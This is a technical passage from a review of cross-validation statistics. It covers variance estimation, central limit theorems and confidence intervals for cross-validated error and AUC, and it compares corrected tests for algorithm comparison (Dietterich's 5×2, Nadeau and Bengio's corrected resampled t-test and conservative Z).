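K-fold always trains on at least half of the data, so it never meets the condition. With 500 observations, two-fold cross-validation trains on 250 and would need 502, while ten-fold trains on 450 and would need 902. Fuchs and Krautenbacher (2014), in *A variance decomposition and a Central Limit Theorem for empirical losses*, proved that the variance of K-fold has an unbiased estimator if the analyst has enough extra observations to reach 2g + 2, and otherwise has none. The negative result is broader than Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem because it also covers estimators that fit further models to other subsets of the data. However, it assumes that no unbiased estimator of μ² can use fewer than 2g + 2 observations, which Fuchs and Krautenbacher consider plausible but very hard to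 prove. The positive result has little practical value for ten folds, because an analyst with 402 spare observations could use them as a test set.

Few analysts use these estimators, partly because they require a small training set. With 500 patients, g can be at most 249, so the interval describes models trained on less than half the data. Fuchs and colleagues illustrated their method on 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 gene measurements each, comparing two penalty settings for a logistic regression. The condition allowed at most 30 training samples, and they chose 26 to keep the variance estimate from being too unstable. The estimated difference in error rate was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.07. This interval applies to classifiers trained on 26 samples, although a researcher would normally train the final model on all 62.

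Computation is another obstacle, because there are too many possible subsets to evaluate them all and analysts must sample them at random. Fuchs and colleagues needed 29 separate averages for the colon data and used 100,000 random draws for each, so they had to fit models in 2.9 million draws. Wang and Lindsay reduced the computation by repeatedly partitioning the data into separate blocks and using the same blocks for the error estimate and its variance.

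Random sampling also makes the result unreliable, because the estimator subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which would be about 0.04 and 0.0397 in the running example. Wang tested the estimator on a much simpler statistic, the sample variance, whose subsets contain only two observations. With 100 normal observations, 130 of 500 variance estimates were negative when the estimator used 10,000 random pairs of subsets, and none were negative when it used a million. Computing a million pairs is quick for the sample variance but not for a model that takes a minute to fit.

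Allowing some bias removes some of these difficulties. *A general class of linearly extrapolated variance estimators* describes a method that compares estimates from separate subsamples and scales the result up to the full sample size. The resulting variance estimate is an average of squares, so it is never negative, but it is biased upward. Wang's refinement removes most of that bias, and in the simulations its mean squared error was usually below that of the unbiased estimator, especially in small samples. For K-fold itself, *Pseudo-Kernel Method in U-Statistic Variance Estimation with Large Kernel Size* (Wang and Lindsay, 2017) approximates the cross-validation estimate by a function of pairs of observations. This avoids the half-sample limit but introduces a small bias. In the paper's model-selection experiments, the method performed about as well as the bootstrap and the jackknife (which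 recomputes an estimate with one observation removed at a time) and ran much faster than both.

### Citations that go beyond the theorem

Later papers often drop the theorem's conditions. Fuchs and colleagues themselves write that Bengio and Grandvalet showed the variance has no unbiased estimator, without adding "under all distributions". *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019), however, keeps the word "universal" and mentions approximations for particular error distributions and learning algorithms.

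*The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) makes the strongest claim, that unbiased estimation of the variance "is impossible" for both K-fold and random splits. For random splits, it relies on Nadeau and Bengio's earlier result, which rules out only general estimators built from linear and quadratic terms in the observed losses. Fuchs and Krautenbacher's theory provides a counterexample to the broader claim: if each split trains on g of the n observations and n is at least 2g + 2, the variance has an unbiased estimator, although computing it requires fitting models on additional subsets.

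## Large-sample theory of when the simple interval is valid

The variance of a K-fold cross-validation estimate has no unbiased estimator, but a biased estimate can still become accurate as the sample grows. The naive variance estimate, which pools the losses from all folds, becomes accurate for many models if the interval is meant to cover the average test error of the K trained models. The proofs also assume stability, meaning that replacing one training observation barely changes a model's losses.

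Choosing the fold-average test error as the target removes most of the correlation. If all ten fold models in the running example happen to be poor, their held-out losses are high together, and the pooled formula does not account for this shared rise. But the fold-average test error rises by the same amount, so the gap between the estimate and its target stays the same. This gap is the average of the n centred losses, where a centred loss is a held-out loss minus the true risk of the model that made the prediction.

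Two centred losses from the same fold are uncorrelated, because they come from one fixed model applied to two independent observations. Two from different folds can be correlated, because each observation helped train the model that scored the other. The covariance would be zero if either observation had not done so, so its size depends on how much each observation changes the other's centred loss. Let Δ be the average squared change in a centred loss from replacing one training observation. No covariance between centred losses can be larger than Δ, so together they change the variance of the average by at most Δ. The part of that variance that does not come from these covariances shrinks like 1/n, so the covariances become negligible relative to it if nΔ approaches zero.

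### Stable and unstable learners

A model that predicts every new value with the training average is stable. Replacing one of 450 training values moves the average by 1/450 of the difference between the old and new values. In the running example, with normal data and squared error, nΔ is about 1% of the variance of a single loss, and it falls as the sample grows.

The majority rule is unstable when the labels are close to evenly split. If a training set has 451 labels, each a fair coin flip, and one is replaced, the other 450 tie with probability 3.8%. The replacement differs from the original half the time, so the rule reverses its prediction for everyone in 1.9% of cases. Multiplying 0.019 by the sample size gives nΔ of about 9, compared with a loss variance of 0.25, and nΔ grows like √n. All three targets equal 50% here, so the naive interval is too narrow for each of them.

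An interval requires more stability than a point estimate does. For leave-one-out with zero-one loss, let ε be the probability that removing one training observation changes the loss on a new case. Lei proves that the average squared gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the risk of the fitted model is at most 1/n + 6ε. If ε goes to zero as n grows, the estimate's error does too. With 500 observations and ε = 0.001, however, the bound allows a typical error of 9 percentage points, five times the naive standard error. For a normal approximation to have the right width, the typical change in a loss from removing one observation must shrink faster than 1/√n.

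### The central limit theorem for fold-average test error

Bayle and colleagues use the name loss stability for Δ. They proved that if nΔ/σ_V² approaches zero, and a few extreme losses do not dominate the variance, then

√n × (cross-validation estimate − fold-average test error) / σ_V

approaches a standard normal distribution. Here σ_V² is the validation variance from the two-role identity, the variance across observations of their average loss over possible training sets. The theorem allows any number of folds, including leave-one-out.

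They also proved that two estimates of σ_V² are consistent. The all-pairs estimate compares every held-out loss with the overall mean:

σ̂²_all = Σ(e_i − ē)² / n.

The within-fold estimate compares each loss with the mean ē_k of its own fold, then averages over folds of size m = n/K:

σ̂²_within = (1/K) Σ_k [ Σ_{i in fold k} (e_i − ē_k)² / (m − 1) ].

The interval is ē ± 1.96 σ̂/√n. The all-pairs version is the pooled naive interval, except that it divides by n instead of n − 1. In the running example, σ̂²_all is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1600. The accuracies listed earlier for the ten folds give σ̂²_within = 0.1608, and both standard errors round to 0.0179. The within-fold estimate is undefined for leave-one-out, where each fold has one observation. The all-pairs estimate is still defined there, but its proof needs a further, mild stability condition on the uncentred losses.

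The theorem's stability condition, that nΔ goes to zero, fails for accuracy even with an ordinary classifier such as logistic regression. Zero-one loss changes by one when a prediction flips and otherwise stays the same, so Δ is roughly the probability of a flip. Replacing one patient moves the decision boundary of a logistic regression by an amount of order 1/n, which flips a share of predictions also of order 1/n, so nΔ approaches a constant instead of zero.

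A weaker condition in the same paper covers this case when the number of folds is fixed. For zero-one loss, the condition holds if models trained on separate samples disagree on a share of new cases that shrinks to zero as the samples grow. For logistic regression, this share typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the simple interval for accuracy is valid in large samples with five or ten folds. An analyst can roughly estimate the disagreement by training two models on separate halves of the data and counting the cases they classify differently.

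Some intervals have guarantees that hold at every sample size, but they are too wide to use. Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. Its narrowest version was 91 times wider than the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

### Experiments on particle and flight data

Bayle and colleagues tested their interval on two large public datasets, which left them enough spare data to estimate each fitted model's true error. They measured the classification error of a random forest, a neural network and a penalised logistic regression on the Higgs data from particle physics, and the squared error of a random forest, a neural network and ridge regression on flight delay data. They used ten folds and samples of 700 to 11,000 observations, and estimated coverage from 500 training sets.

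The 95% intervals covered the fold-average test error close to 95% of the time, even with 700 observations. With 500 repetitions, the coverage estimates are accurate to about two percentage points. Leave-one-out intervals for ridge regression behaved almost identically to the ten-fold ones. Uncorrected intervals from repeated random splits covered their target too rarely in every case.

These results support the theorem for the stable models it was meant for. Bayle and colleagues chose strong penalties and shallow trees to keep the models stable, and their smallest sample was larger than many medical datasets. They measured coverage only for the average error of the models trained during resampling, so the experiments do not show how often the interval covers expected risk.

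### Expected risk and the variation from refitting

Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved central limit theorems for both the fold-average test error and the expected risk at the smaller training size (450 in the running example). The limiting variance is the validation part alone for the fold-average target and, for expected risk, the first-order variance from the two-role identity, σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀. Austern and Zhou use different symbols, but O'Connell and Speiser show that the three terms match.

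The theorem for expected risk needs stronger assumptions. Austern and Zhou still limit how much one observation can change a loss, but they also limit how much that change depends on any other observation. They also require the average effect of an observation on the model's risk to be of order 1/n or smaller.

For models with a fixed number of smoothly fitted parameters, they derived formulas for the extra terms. Let g_i be the gradient of the training loss at observation i, H the average curvature of the training loss, and G the slope of the expected evaluation loss, all at the parameter values that the fit approaches in large samples. Observation i moves the fitted parameters by about −H⁻¹g_i/n, so its training influence is

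T_i = −GᵀH⁻¹g_i.

T_i has variance σ_T² and covariance γ₀ with the loss on observation i. If the same loss is used to train and evaluate the model, G is zero and both terms vanish. If the evaluation loss is smooth, an analyst could estimate all these quantities without refitting the model.

Accuracy is usually a mismatched case because most classifiers are trained with a loss other than zero-one loss. Austern and Zhou studied a linear discriminant classifier with one input variable, which assigns each case to the class with the closer training average. For one pair of class distributions and two folds, n times the variance of the cross-validated accuracy approaches 0.326. The variance of a single zero-one loss is at most 0.25, so the naive standard error is at least 12% too small, and a nominal 95% interval covers expected risk at most about 91% of the time.

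The naive standard error was much less accurate in smaller samples. In the simulations with 160 observations, n times the variance was 1.13, so the true standard error was at least 2.1 times the naive one. This scaled variance came close to its limit only at about 1,280 observations. With another pair of class distributions, it was near its limit even at 40. An analyst usually doesn't know which case applies, so a sample of a few hundred may be too small for the large-sample formula.

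### The replace-one estimator

The extra terms are hard to estimate from one run of cross-validation, because the analyst cannot see how the result would change with different data. Austern and Zhou therefore proposed changing the data one observation at a time:

1. Divide the dataset into two halves, and run K-fold cross-validation on the first half.
2. Replace one observation in the first half with one from the second half, and run cross-validation again.
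3. Put the original observation back, and repeat with the next pair until every observation in the first half has had a turn.
4. Add up the squared changes in the cross-validation estimate and multiply by n/2.

Their proposed standard error is the square root of the result, divided by √n. Unlike the estimators that Bengio and Grandvalet ruled out, this one uses many additional model fits and is consistent rather than unbiased.

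The published formula makes the standard error too large by a factor of √2. In the running example, each half has 250 observations. In large samples, the estimate on one half is approximately an average of 250 independent influences, each with variance V = σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀. Replacing one observation changes this average by the difference of two influences divided by 250, and the square of that change averages 2V/250². The formula adds up 250 such squares and multiplies the sum by 250, which gives 2V instead of V. The original interval was therefore about 41% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval would cover expected risk about 99.4% of the time.

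Austern and Zhou's own simulation does not show this overcoverage. For ridge regression, their 95% intervals covered expected risk 92.9% of the time with 20 observations and between 94.9% and 95.5% with 100 to 800. The simulation presumably used a correctly scaled version of the formula.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than the scaling error. With ten folds, the running example requires 251 runs of cross-validation, or 2,510 model fits. Ridge regression has an algebraic shortcut, but most models do not. The method also measures the effect of replacing observations in a sample of 250 and assumes that, after rescaling, the effect is the same in a sample of 500.

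### How the target decides whether the interval is too narrow

The same interval can be correct for one target and too narrow for another. The table gives n times the large-sample variance of the estimate's error for each target.

| Target | Variance × n | Pooled naive interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fold-average test error | σ_V² | Correct |
| Expected risk at training size 450 | σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀ | Too narrow if σ_T² + 2γ₀ is positive, too wide if it is negative |
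| Risk of the final model, trained on all 500 | σ_V² | Correct if the change in training size has little effect |

The last row follows from O'Connell and Speiser's first-order expansion, in which the cross-validation estimate and the final model's risk both contain the average of the training influences. Many mislabelled records in the sample, for example, would make both worse by about the same amount. The difference between them therefore depends only on the validation influences. In large samples, a hospital estimating the accuracy of the model it is about to install can use the simple interval, but a researcher making a claim about the learning procedure may need a wider one.

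This argument assumes that the joint effects of several observations are negligible and that losing 50 training observations matters less than the standard error. Neither assumption is safe for a flexible model with many inputs and few observations. The argument is consistent with Bates and colleagues' finding that cross-validation tracks expected risk better in ordinary linear regression. Training influences are zero at first order there, so the two targets differ only by terms too small to affect the interval in large samples.

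Lei gives a condition under which the theorems for the fold-average test error and the expected risk become equivalent. In O'Connell and Speiser's notation, this condition is σ_T² = 0, which implies γ₀ = 0. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report that for stable methods such as linear regression, the test data usually contribute more randomness than the training data.

Extending the theory from 450 training observations to 500 requires a different kind of stability. Lei distinguishes replacing an observation from removing one, and gives the example of an estimator that equals the sample average when the sample size is even and the average plus 1 when it is odd. Replacing an observation barely changes this estimator, but removing an observation shifts it by about 1. Few real learners behave like this, but the example shows why theorems based on replacement apply only at the training size that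 cross-validation used. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found no practical method with a proof of correct large-sample coverage for either kind of risk at the full sample size.

### An interval for cross-validated AUC

In *Computationally Efficient Confidence Intervals for Cross-Validated Area Under the ROC Curve Estimates*, LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015) derived a standard error for cross-validated AUC using influence curves, which approximate each observation's effect on an estimate.

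For a positive case, the relevant quantity is the share of negative cases in its fold that the model ranks below it. For a negative case, it is the share of positive cases ranked above it. Let s₁² and s₀² be the variances of these shares among the n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases. In large samples, the standard error is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Suppose 100 of the 500 patients are positive, the AUC is 0.80, and s₁ and s₀ are both 0.22. The standard error is then 0.025, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. The 100 positive cases contribute four times as much to the variance as the 400 negative ones, so adding negative cases would narrow the interval very little.

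The calculation needs no extra model fits, so it takes much less computation than resampling the whole procedure. According to Bayle and colleagues, its proof requires a bounded number of folds and a model whose performance approaches that of some fixed prediction rule. The formula treats the model in each fold as fixed, so, like the pooled interval for accuracy, it omits the variation from refitting. It therefore suits the average AUC of the fold models. O'Connell and Speiser show that the resulting interval can be too narrow or too wide for the expected AUC of the learning procedure, and that the older formula by DeLong and colleagues for a fixed model's AUC has the same limitation.

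### A normal limit that keeps every variance term

O'Connell and Speiser extended the theory for expected risk beyond K-fold to random splits, the bootstrap and AUC, and dropped the requirement that the joint effects of several observations vanish. Their theorem requires that n times the variance converges, that no single observation dominates the estimate, and that the effect of each observation depends only weakly on the others, or strongly on only a few of them. The estimate is then approximately normal, with a variance that includes the joint effects.

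An interval is valid under this theorem if its variance estimate is consistent for the whole variance. O'Connell and Speiser list which parts of the variance several existing estimates capture. The table adds the replace-one estimator to their list.

| Variance estimate | What it captures in large samples |
|---|---|
| Pooled, all-pairs or within-fold | The validation part, σ_V²/n |
| Influence-curve formula for AUC | The validation part for AUC |
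| Replace-one, with the √2 correction | Validation and refitting, (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n |
| Spread of repeated K-fold estimates | Split noise only |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction for random splits | The full first-order variance, but only if σ_T² and γ₀ satisfy a particular equation |
| Nested cross-validation | Error around the risk of the fitted model |
| Bootstrap of the entire cross-validation procedure | Validation and refitting, but not joint effects or the extra variance from using few random splits |

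None of these estimates captures every term for every model. O'Connell and Speiser instead suggest estimating the population, drawing new datasets from it, and rerunning the whole procedure on each one with the same splits. This would reproduce every source of variance, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the estimated population resembles the real one. They leave practical estimators for complex models to future work.

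### Comparing two stable models

Researchers often want an interval for the difference in error between two models. The central limit theorem also applies to this difference, with the difference in the models' losses on each observation in place of a single model's loss. But the theorem requires nΔ to be small relative to σ_V², and for a difference, σ_V² can shrink to zero if the two models approach the same predictions as the sample grows. An instability that would be harmless for either model alone can then be too large for the theorem to apply to their difference.

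Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that this happens with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They compared two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties, assuming independent normal inputs and a true linear relationship. Each fit is stable on its own, but if at least one true coefficient is zero, the ratio nΔ/σ_V² for the comparison grows at least as fast as √n, so more data makes the instability worse.

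The reason is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that they also analysed. It moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if that would change its sign. Two slightly different penalties give coefficients that differ by about 1/n if both are nonzero, and not at all if both are zero. When the true coefficient is zero, its estimate is typically of order 1/√n, and so is the threshold. Replacing one observation moves the estimate by about 1/n, so it crosses the threshold with probability of about 1/√n. Each crossing changes the loss difference by about 1/n. Δ is therefore about 1/√n × 1/n², while σ_V² is about 1/n², so nΔ/σ_V² is about √n.

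Bayle, Janson and Mackey ran simulations with ten inputs, six of which had true coefficients of zero, using ten-fold cross-validation on samples of 100 to 100,000 observations. The within-fold formula underestimated the variance of the comparison, and the intervals covered the true difference far too rarely. This also happened when an inner cross-validation chose the Lasso penalty. But comparisons between two ridge regressions were stable, and so were soft-thresholding comparisons in which every true coefficient was nonzero. No one has proved whether this kind of instability always makes the interval invalid.

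Signs of this problem had already appeared in the experiments on particle and flight data, where Bayle and colleagues weakened the neural network's penalty and let the random forest grow deeper trees. Tests comparing algorithms then gave false alarms more often than their nominal 5%, except for a test based on a single held-out set. Intervals for each learner's own error still had good coverage, but this does not show that an interval for the difference between two learners is valid.

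Bayle, Janson and Mackey offer a fallback for comparing two models that requires only the individual intervals to be valid. The analyst computes a 97.5% interval for each model, from L₁ to U₁ and from L₂ to U₂, and reports the interval from L₁ − U₂ to U₁ − L₂ for the difference. In large samples, each individual interval misses its true value at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time.

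The fallback interval is much wider than the direct one. Suppose two classifiers are both 80% accurate on the 500 patients, and exactly one of them is right for 26 patients. The direct interval for the difference in accuracy is 0 ± 2.0 percentage points, while the fallback gives 0 ± 8.0. The fallback ignores that the two models make mostly the same mistakes, and accounting for this overlap is the main advantage of comparing them on the same data.

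## False-alarm experiments and corrected tests for repeated splits

Researchers can check a standard error by comparing two algorithms that they have made equally good, so that any significant difference is a mistake. In each round, they draw a new dataset, run both algorithms on it and apply the test. The share of rounds with a significant result is the false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, which should be 5% for a test at the 5% level.

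The false-alarm rate is one minus the coverage, because a 5% test is significant exactly when the matching 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, which is the true difference here. A false-alarm rate of 20% therefore means 80% coverage. If the difference between two algorithms behaved like the accuracy in the running example, a test using the naive formula for 90/10 random splits would give false alarms 18% of the time with 10 splits, 57% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

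Two algorithms can be equally good at one training size and not at another. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule on a letter-recognition task, distorting the rule's distance measure to raise its error to the tree's. When trained on 150 examples, both misclassified about 69% of letters. With the same distortion and 270 training examples, the tree misclassified 59% and the nearest-neighbour rule 62%. Finding a difference with a test that trains on 270 examples would be correct, so the experimenter has to equalise the algorithms at the training size the test uses.

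### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, asked which of two algorithms will produce more accurate classifiers from datasets of a given size. One of his examples is an email program that learns from each user's own messages to filter junk mail. Every user will end up with a different fitted model, so the seller has to choose a learning algorithm, and the target is expected risk.

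Dietterich's first experiment involved no training. He gave every case in an artificial population a probability that algorithm A would misclassify it and another for algorithm B. Half of the cases were easier for A, and the other half were easier for B by the same amount, so the overall error rates were equal. A sample with slightly too many cases from one half makes one algorithm look better, and a sound test has to allow for this. For the cross-validated test, Dietterich also shifted all the error probabilities by a random amount in each fold, to imitate good and bad training sets. He then repeated most of the comparison with real learning algorithms and realistic data.

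Two of the five tests use a single division into training and test data. The difference-of-proportions test compares the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets. McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one of the two models gets wrong. If A alone errs on a cases and B alone on b cases, the result is significant at the 5% level when

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b) > 3.84.

Suppose an analyst holds out 167 of the 500 patients, and A alone misclassifies 12 of them while B alone misclassifies 4. The statistic is 49/16, or 3.06, which is not significant.

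The resampled t-test was the most popular of the five in machine learning at the time. It applies the naive standard error to the differences in error from repeated random splits, which typically use two thirds of the data for training. The 10-fold t-test does the same with the ten differences from one run of cross-validation. The fifth, the 5×2 test, was Dietterich's own proposal. The table lists his conclusions about the tests.

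| Test | Fits per algorithm | False alarms | Power to detect real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of proportions | 1 | Too many in some situations | Low |
| McNemar | 1 | Few | Slightly below 5×2 |
| Resampled t | One per split | Far too many | Dropped before the power experiments |
| 10-fold t | 10 | Somewhat too many | Highest |
| 5×2 | 10 | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar |

Dietterich recommended McNemar's test when an analyst can run the algorithms only once, and the 5×2 cross-validation test when the analyst can run them ten times. McNemar's test has a low false-alarm rate, but it compares two fitted models and doesn't measure how much the comparison would change with other training data.

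The artificial population probably made the resampled t-test look more reliable than it would be on real data. The simulation drew a new random outcome each time a case entered a test set, whereas a trained model tends to make the same mistake on the same case across splits. Real repeated splits therefore share more of their errors than the simulated ones did.

The 10-fold t-test raised too many false alarms even though its test sets do not overlap. On the letter-recognition task, Dietterich found a significant correlation between the differences from two folds of one run, but none between folds from runs on independent data. On synthetic data, overlapping training sets caused the test to underestimate the variance only slightly. The larger problem was that the mean difference was occasionally far off, which produced very large t values.

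### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's remedy was to replace the mean difference with the difference from a single fold. The test has four steps:

1. Split the data randomly into two halves. Train both algorithms on each half and test them on the other, which gives two differences in error, d₁ and d₂.
2. Compute the variance of this pair, s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2.
3. Repeat with new random halves until there are five pairs.
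4. Divide the very first difference by the square root of the average variance:

t = d₁ (first pair) / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5].

The result is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.57 or below −2.57, the critical values for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Dietterich chose two folds because the two training sets then share no observations and the test sets are large.

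The two differences in a pair are still dependent. Dietterich's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier on a dataset where one class forms a small cluster. If the whole cluster lands in one half, both folds have high error. One model misclassifies the entire cluster because it never trained on it, and the other wrongly treats some of the cluster's points as the nearest neighbours of its test cases. If the cluster divides evenly, both folds do well. The five variances are also dependent, because they come from the same data. In exploratory runs, using either fewer or more than five repetitions increased the false-alarm rate. Dietterich tentatively suggests that fewer repetitions make the variance estimate noisy, while more make the dependence matter more.

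Nadeau and Bengio found a flaw that would remain even if all ten differences were independent and normal. The first difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio does not follow the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. An analyst can fix this by leaving the first pair out of the denominator and using four degrees of freedom. The analyst can instead use √2 times the average of the first pair as the numerator, because the pair's sum and difference are independent under the same assumptions.

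Using the first difference as the numerator is also arbitrary. Suppose the five pairs of differences, in percentage points, are (6, 3), (2, 4), (5, 1), (3, 5) and (4, 2). Their variances are 4.5, 2, 8, 2 and 2, so the denominator is √3.7, or 1.92. The test gives t = 6/1.92 = 3.1, which is significant. If the second pair had come first, t would have been 2/1.92 = 1.0. With the same data and splits, only three of the ten differences would give a significant result as the numerator.

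In the running example, the 5×2 cross-validation test also compares algorithms trained on 250 patients. An analyst who intends to train on all 500 has to assume that the better algorithm at 250 is also better at 500.

### Deriving the correction for random splits

Nadeau and Bengio kept the average over all splits and corrected its standard error instead. Let the S split scores be either the accuracies of one algorithm or the differences between two. Each score has variance V, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

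Var = V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/S].

The analyst can compute the sample variance s² of the scores, but on average it equals only V(1 − ρ), because, like the fold recipe, it misses anything that moves all the scores together. Dividing one expression by the other gives

Var = [1/S + ρ/(1 − ρ)] × (average value of s²).

The naive formula is the special case ρ = 0. With any positive correlation, its estimate is too small, and the shortfall grows with the number of splits.

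However, ρ is unknown, and there is no general way to estimate it from the scores. Nadeau and Bengio therefore used the value for a predictor that does not depend on the training data, which is simple to calculate. An example is a diagnostic rule with a cut-off fixed years ago. The rule's loss on a given patient is the same in every split, so the scores from two splits are correlated only because some patients are tested in both.

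Let v be the variance of the loss across patients. A score averages n_test losses, so its variance is v/n_test. Two random test parts share n_test²/n patients on average, which is five in the running example. Each shared patient contributes v/n_test² to the covariance, so the covariance is v/n. Dividing it by the variance gives

ρ = n_test/n, and therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) = n_test/n_train.

The corrected standard error is

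SE = s √(1/S + n_test/n_train).

For a predictor that ignores the training data, the square of this standard error is an unbiased estimate of the variance. If the scores are also jointly normal, dividing the error of the mean by SE gives a t-distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, so the interval has exactly its nominal coverage. For every other predictor, Nadeau and Bengio describe the formula as a gross approximation that is still better than assuming no correlation. Researchers usually cite the journal version, Nadeau and Bengio (2003), for the formula and call the resulting test the corrected resampled t-test.

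In the running example, the 100 random 90/10 splits have a standard deviation of 0.0537. The corrected standard error is

√(1/100 + 1/9) × 0.0537 = 0.0187,

and the 95% interval is about ±3.7 percentage points, from 76.3% to 83.7%. The naive interval was ±1.1 points. With 10 splits the corrected standard error is 2.47 points and with 1,000 it is 1.80, which match the actual standard errors calculated earlier for the same numbers of splits. They match because both calculations leave out training influences.

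By this formula, the average of 100 overlapping scores from 90/10 splits is only as precise as the average of 1/(1/100 + 1/9), or about eight, independent scores. Adding more splits can never raise that number above nine.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for random splits, and it is too cautious for a single run of K-fold cross-validation, where the test parts do not overlap. For the ten fold accuracies listed earlier, it gives a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 from the fold recipe. If the predictor ignores the training data, the corrected standard error is on average 45% too large for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation but only about 5% too large for ten repetitions, so the correction suits repeated K-fold much better.

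### The correction for models that learn

A trained model breaks the assumption behind ρ = n_test/n, because every observation also affects the scores through training. O'Connell and Speiser derived the condition under which the correction is still exact at first order. Let p be the share of the data used for training and q the share used for testing. The condition is

2pγ₀ = (q − p)σ_T²,

where σ_T² is the variance of the training influences and γ₀ is their covariance with the validation influences. For 90/10 splits, γ₀ has to equal −0.44σ_T². The condition holds in large samples if the model minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, since both terms then go to zero. Otherwise the corrected standard error can be too small or too large.

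Their formula also implies what the correction measures. As the number of splits grows, n times the corrected variance approaches

σ_V² + (q/p)²σ_T² − 2(q/p)γ₀,

while the true value is σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀. For 90/10 splits, the corrected variance contains about 1% of σ_T², and γ₀ enters with the wrong sign and a small weight. The correction thus accounts for the reuse of test cases but omits almost all of the variance from refitting the model on different data. With half of the data in each part it would include σ_T² in full, though γ₀ would still have the wrong sign.

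With O'Connell and Speiser's kernel smoother, γ₀ is negative for squared error, and the corrected standard error from many 90/10 splits would be at least 26% too large. For the Brier score, assuming γ₀ is positive, the same standard error would be about a quarter too small, like the naive one.

Nadeau and Bengio had expected the correction to suit stable learners, such as simple parametric models, better than trees or nearest-neighbour rules. They estimated the true correlation by drawing 1,000 datasets for each of several problems. The table shows 95% intervals for the correlation between the scores from two 90/10 splits. The value used in the correction is 0.100.

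| Problem and sample size | First algorithm alone | Second algorithm alone | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcome, 200: sample mean and linear regression | 0.090–0.115 | 0.092–0.117 | 0.062–0.091 |
| Two normal classes, 200: tree and linear classifier | 0.156–0.187 | 0.077–0.097 | 0.090–0.111 |
| Two normal classes, 2,000: tree and linear classifier | 0.126–0.153 | 0.081–0.100 | 0.078–0.100 |
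| Letters, 300: tree and nearest neighbour | 0.099–0.123 | 0.118–0.143 | 0.085–0.106 |

The assumed correlation is about right or slightly too high for differences between two algorithms, which makes the test a little cautious, but it can be much too low for the error of one algorithm. The correlations were highest for the trees on the two-class problem, and using ten times as much data only partly reduced them.

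### The conservative Z

Nadeau and Bengio's second method does not assume a value for ρ. It deliberately estimates a variance that should be larger than the true one:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the average score over S random splits, keeping the test size n_test and reducing the training size.
3. Take half the squared difference between the two averages.
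4. Repeat with M different divisions and average the results.

The two halves contain different observations, so their averages are independent, and step 3 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of such an average. The analyst then uses this variance for the estimate from the full dataset, with the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unbiased estimators for small training sets also use two separate groups.

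In the running example with 15 splits, each half has 250 patients, and each split trains on 200 and tests on 50. If the predictor ignores the training data, the method's estimated standard error averages 2.85 points, while the true value for the full dataset is 2.26. The interval is about ±5.6 points where ±4.4 would be enough, and it covers its target almost 99% of the time. Dividing the data into halves ten times requires 300 model fits, in addition to the 15 for the estimate itself.

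The method is conservative only if the variance falls as the training size grows. Nadeau and Bengio argued that this usually holds because a model trained on more data varies less, but they did not prove it. The method also depends on averaging over many divisions, because a single squared difference is a very noisy estimate of a variance. Averaging worked well in most of their simulations, where squared differences from different divisions were almost uncorrelated. But when they compared the sample mean with linear regression, the correlation was as high as 0.2, so additional divisions helped less.

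### Measured false alarms and power

Nadeau and Bengio trained every algorithm on half of each dataset so that all the tests would address the same question, since 5×2 cross-validation always trains on half. For the random splits, they tested on either the other half or a tenth of the data, leaving 40% unused in the second case. The nominal false-alarm rate was 10%. With 1,000 datasets per problem, the measured rates are accurate to about two percentage points. Most tests used 15 splits, and the conservative Z used ten divisions of the data.

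The ordinary resampled t-test had a false-alarm rate far above 10%. The rate was higher when half of the data was used for testing than when a tenth was, as the formula for ρ predicts. In separate runs with 90/10 splits, the rate also rose with the number of splits. The method Nadeau and Bengio called a bootstrap reruns the whole procedure with new splits and uses the spread of the results. It took much more computation and had nearly the same false-alarm rate.

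The corrected test's false-alarm rate was close to 10% wherever the measured correlation was close to the assumed one, and it erred in the expected direction elsewhere. The exceptions were two regression comparisons where the correlation was about right, but the average difference had a skewed distribution and the test rejected the true difference too often. A correct variance is therefore not enough if the estimate's distribution is far from normal.

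The conservative Z test rejected far too rarely when the test sets were large. When a tenth of the data was used for testing, its false-alarm rate was sometimes slightly above 10% but never far from it, and Nadeau and Bengio judged it the best of the seven methods by this criterion. The rates for the single-split test and the 5×2 test were usually close to 10% but well above it for some comparisons. Nadeau and Bengio add in their conference paper that with 90/10 splits, both new methods had false-alarm rates at or slightly below the target.

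The new methods also detected real differences slightly more often than 5×2 at similar false-alarm rates, even with 40% of the data unused. With all of the data, the corrected test detected them clearly more often than any other test with a comparable false-alarm rate. Nadeau and Bengio attribute the low power of 5×2 to its numerator, which comes from one split instead of 15.

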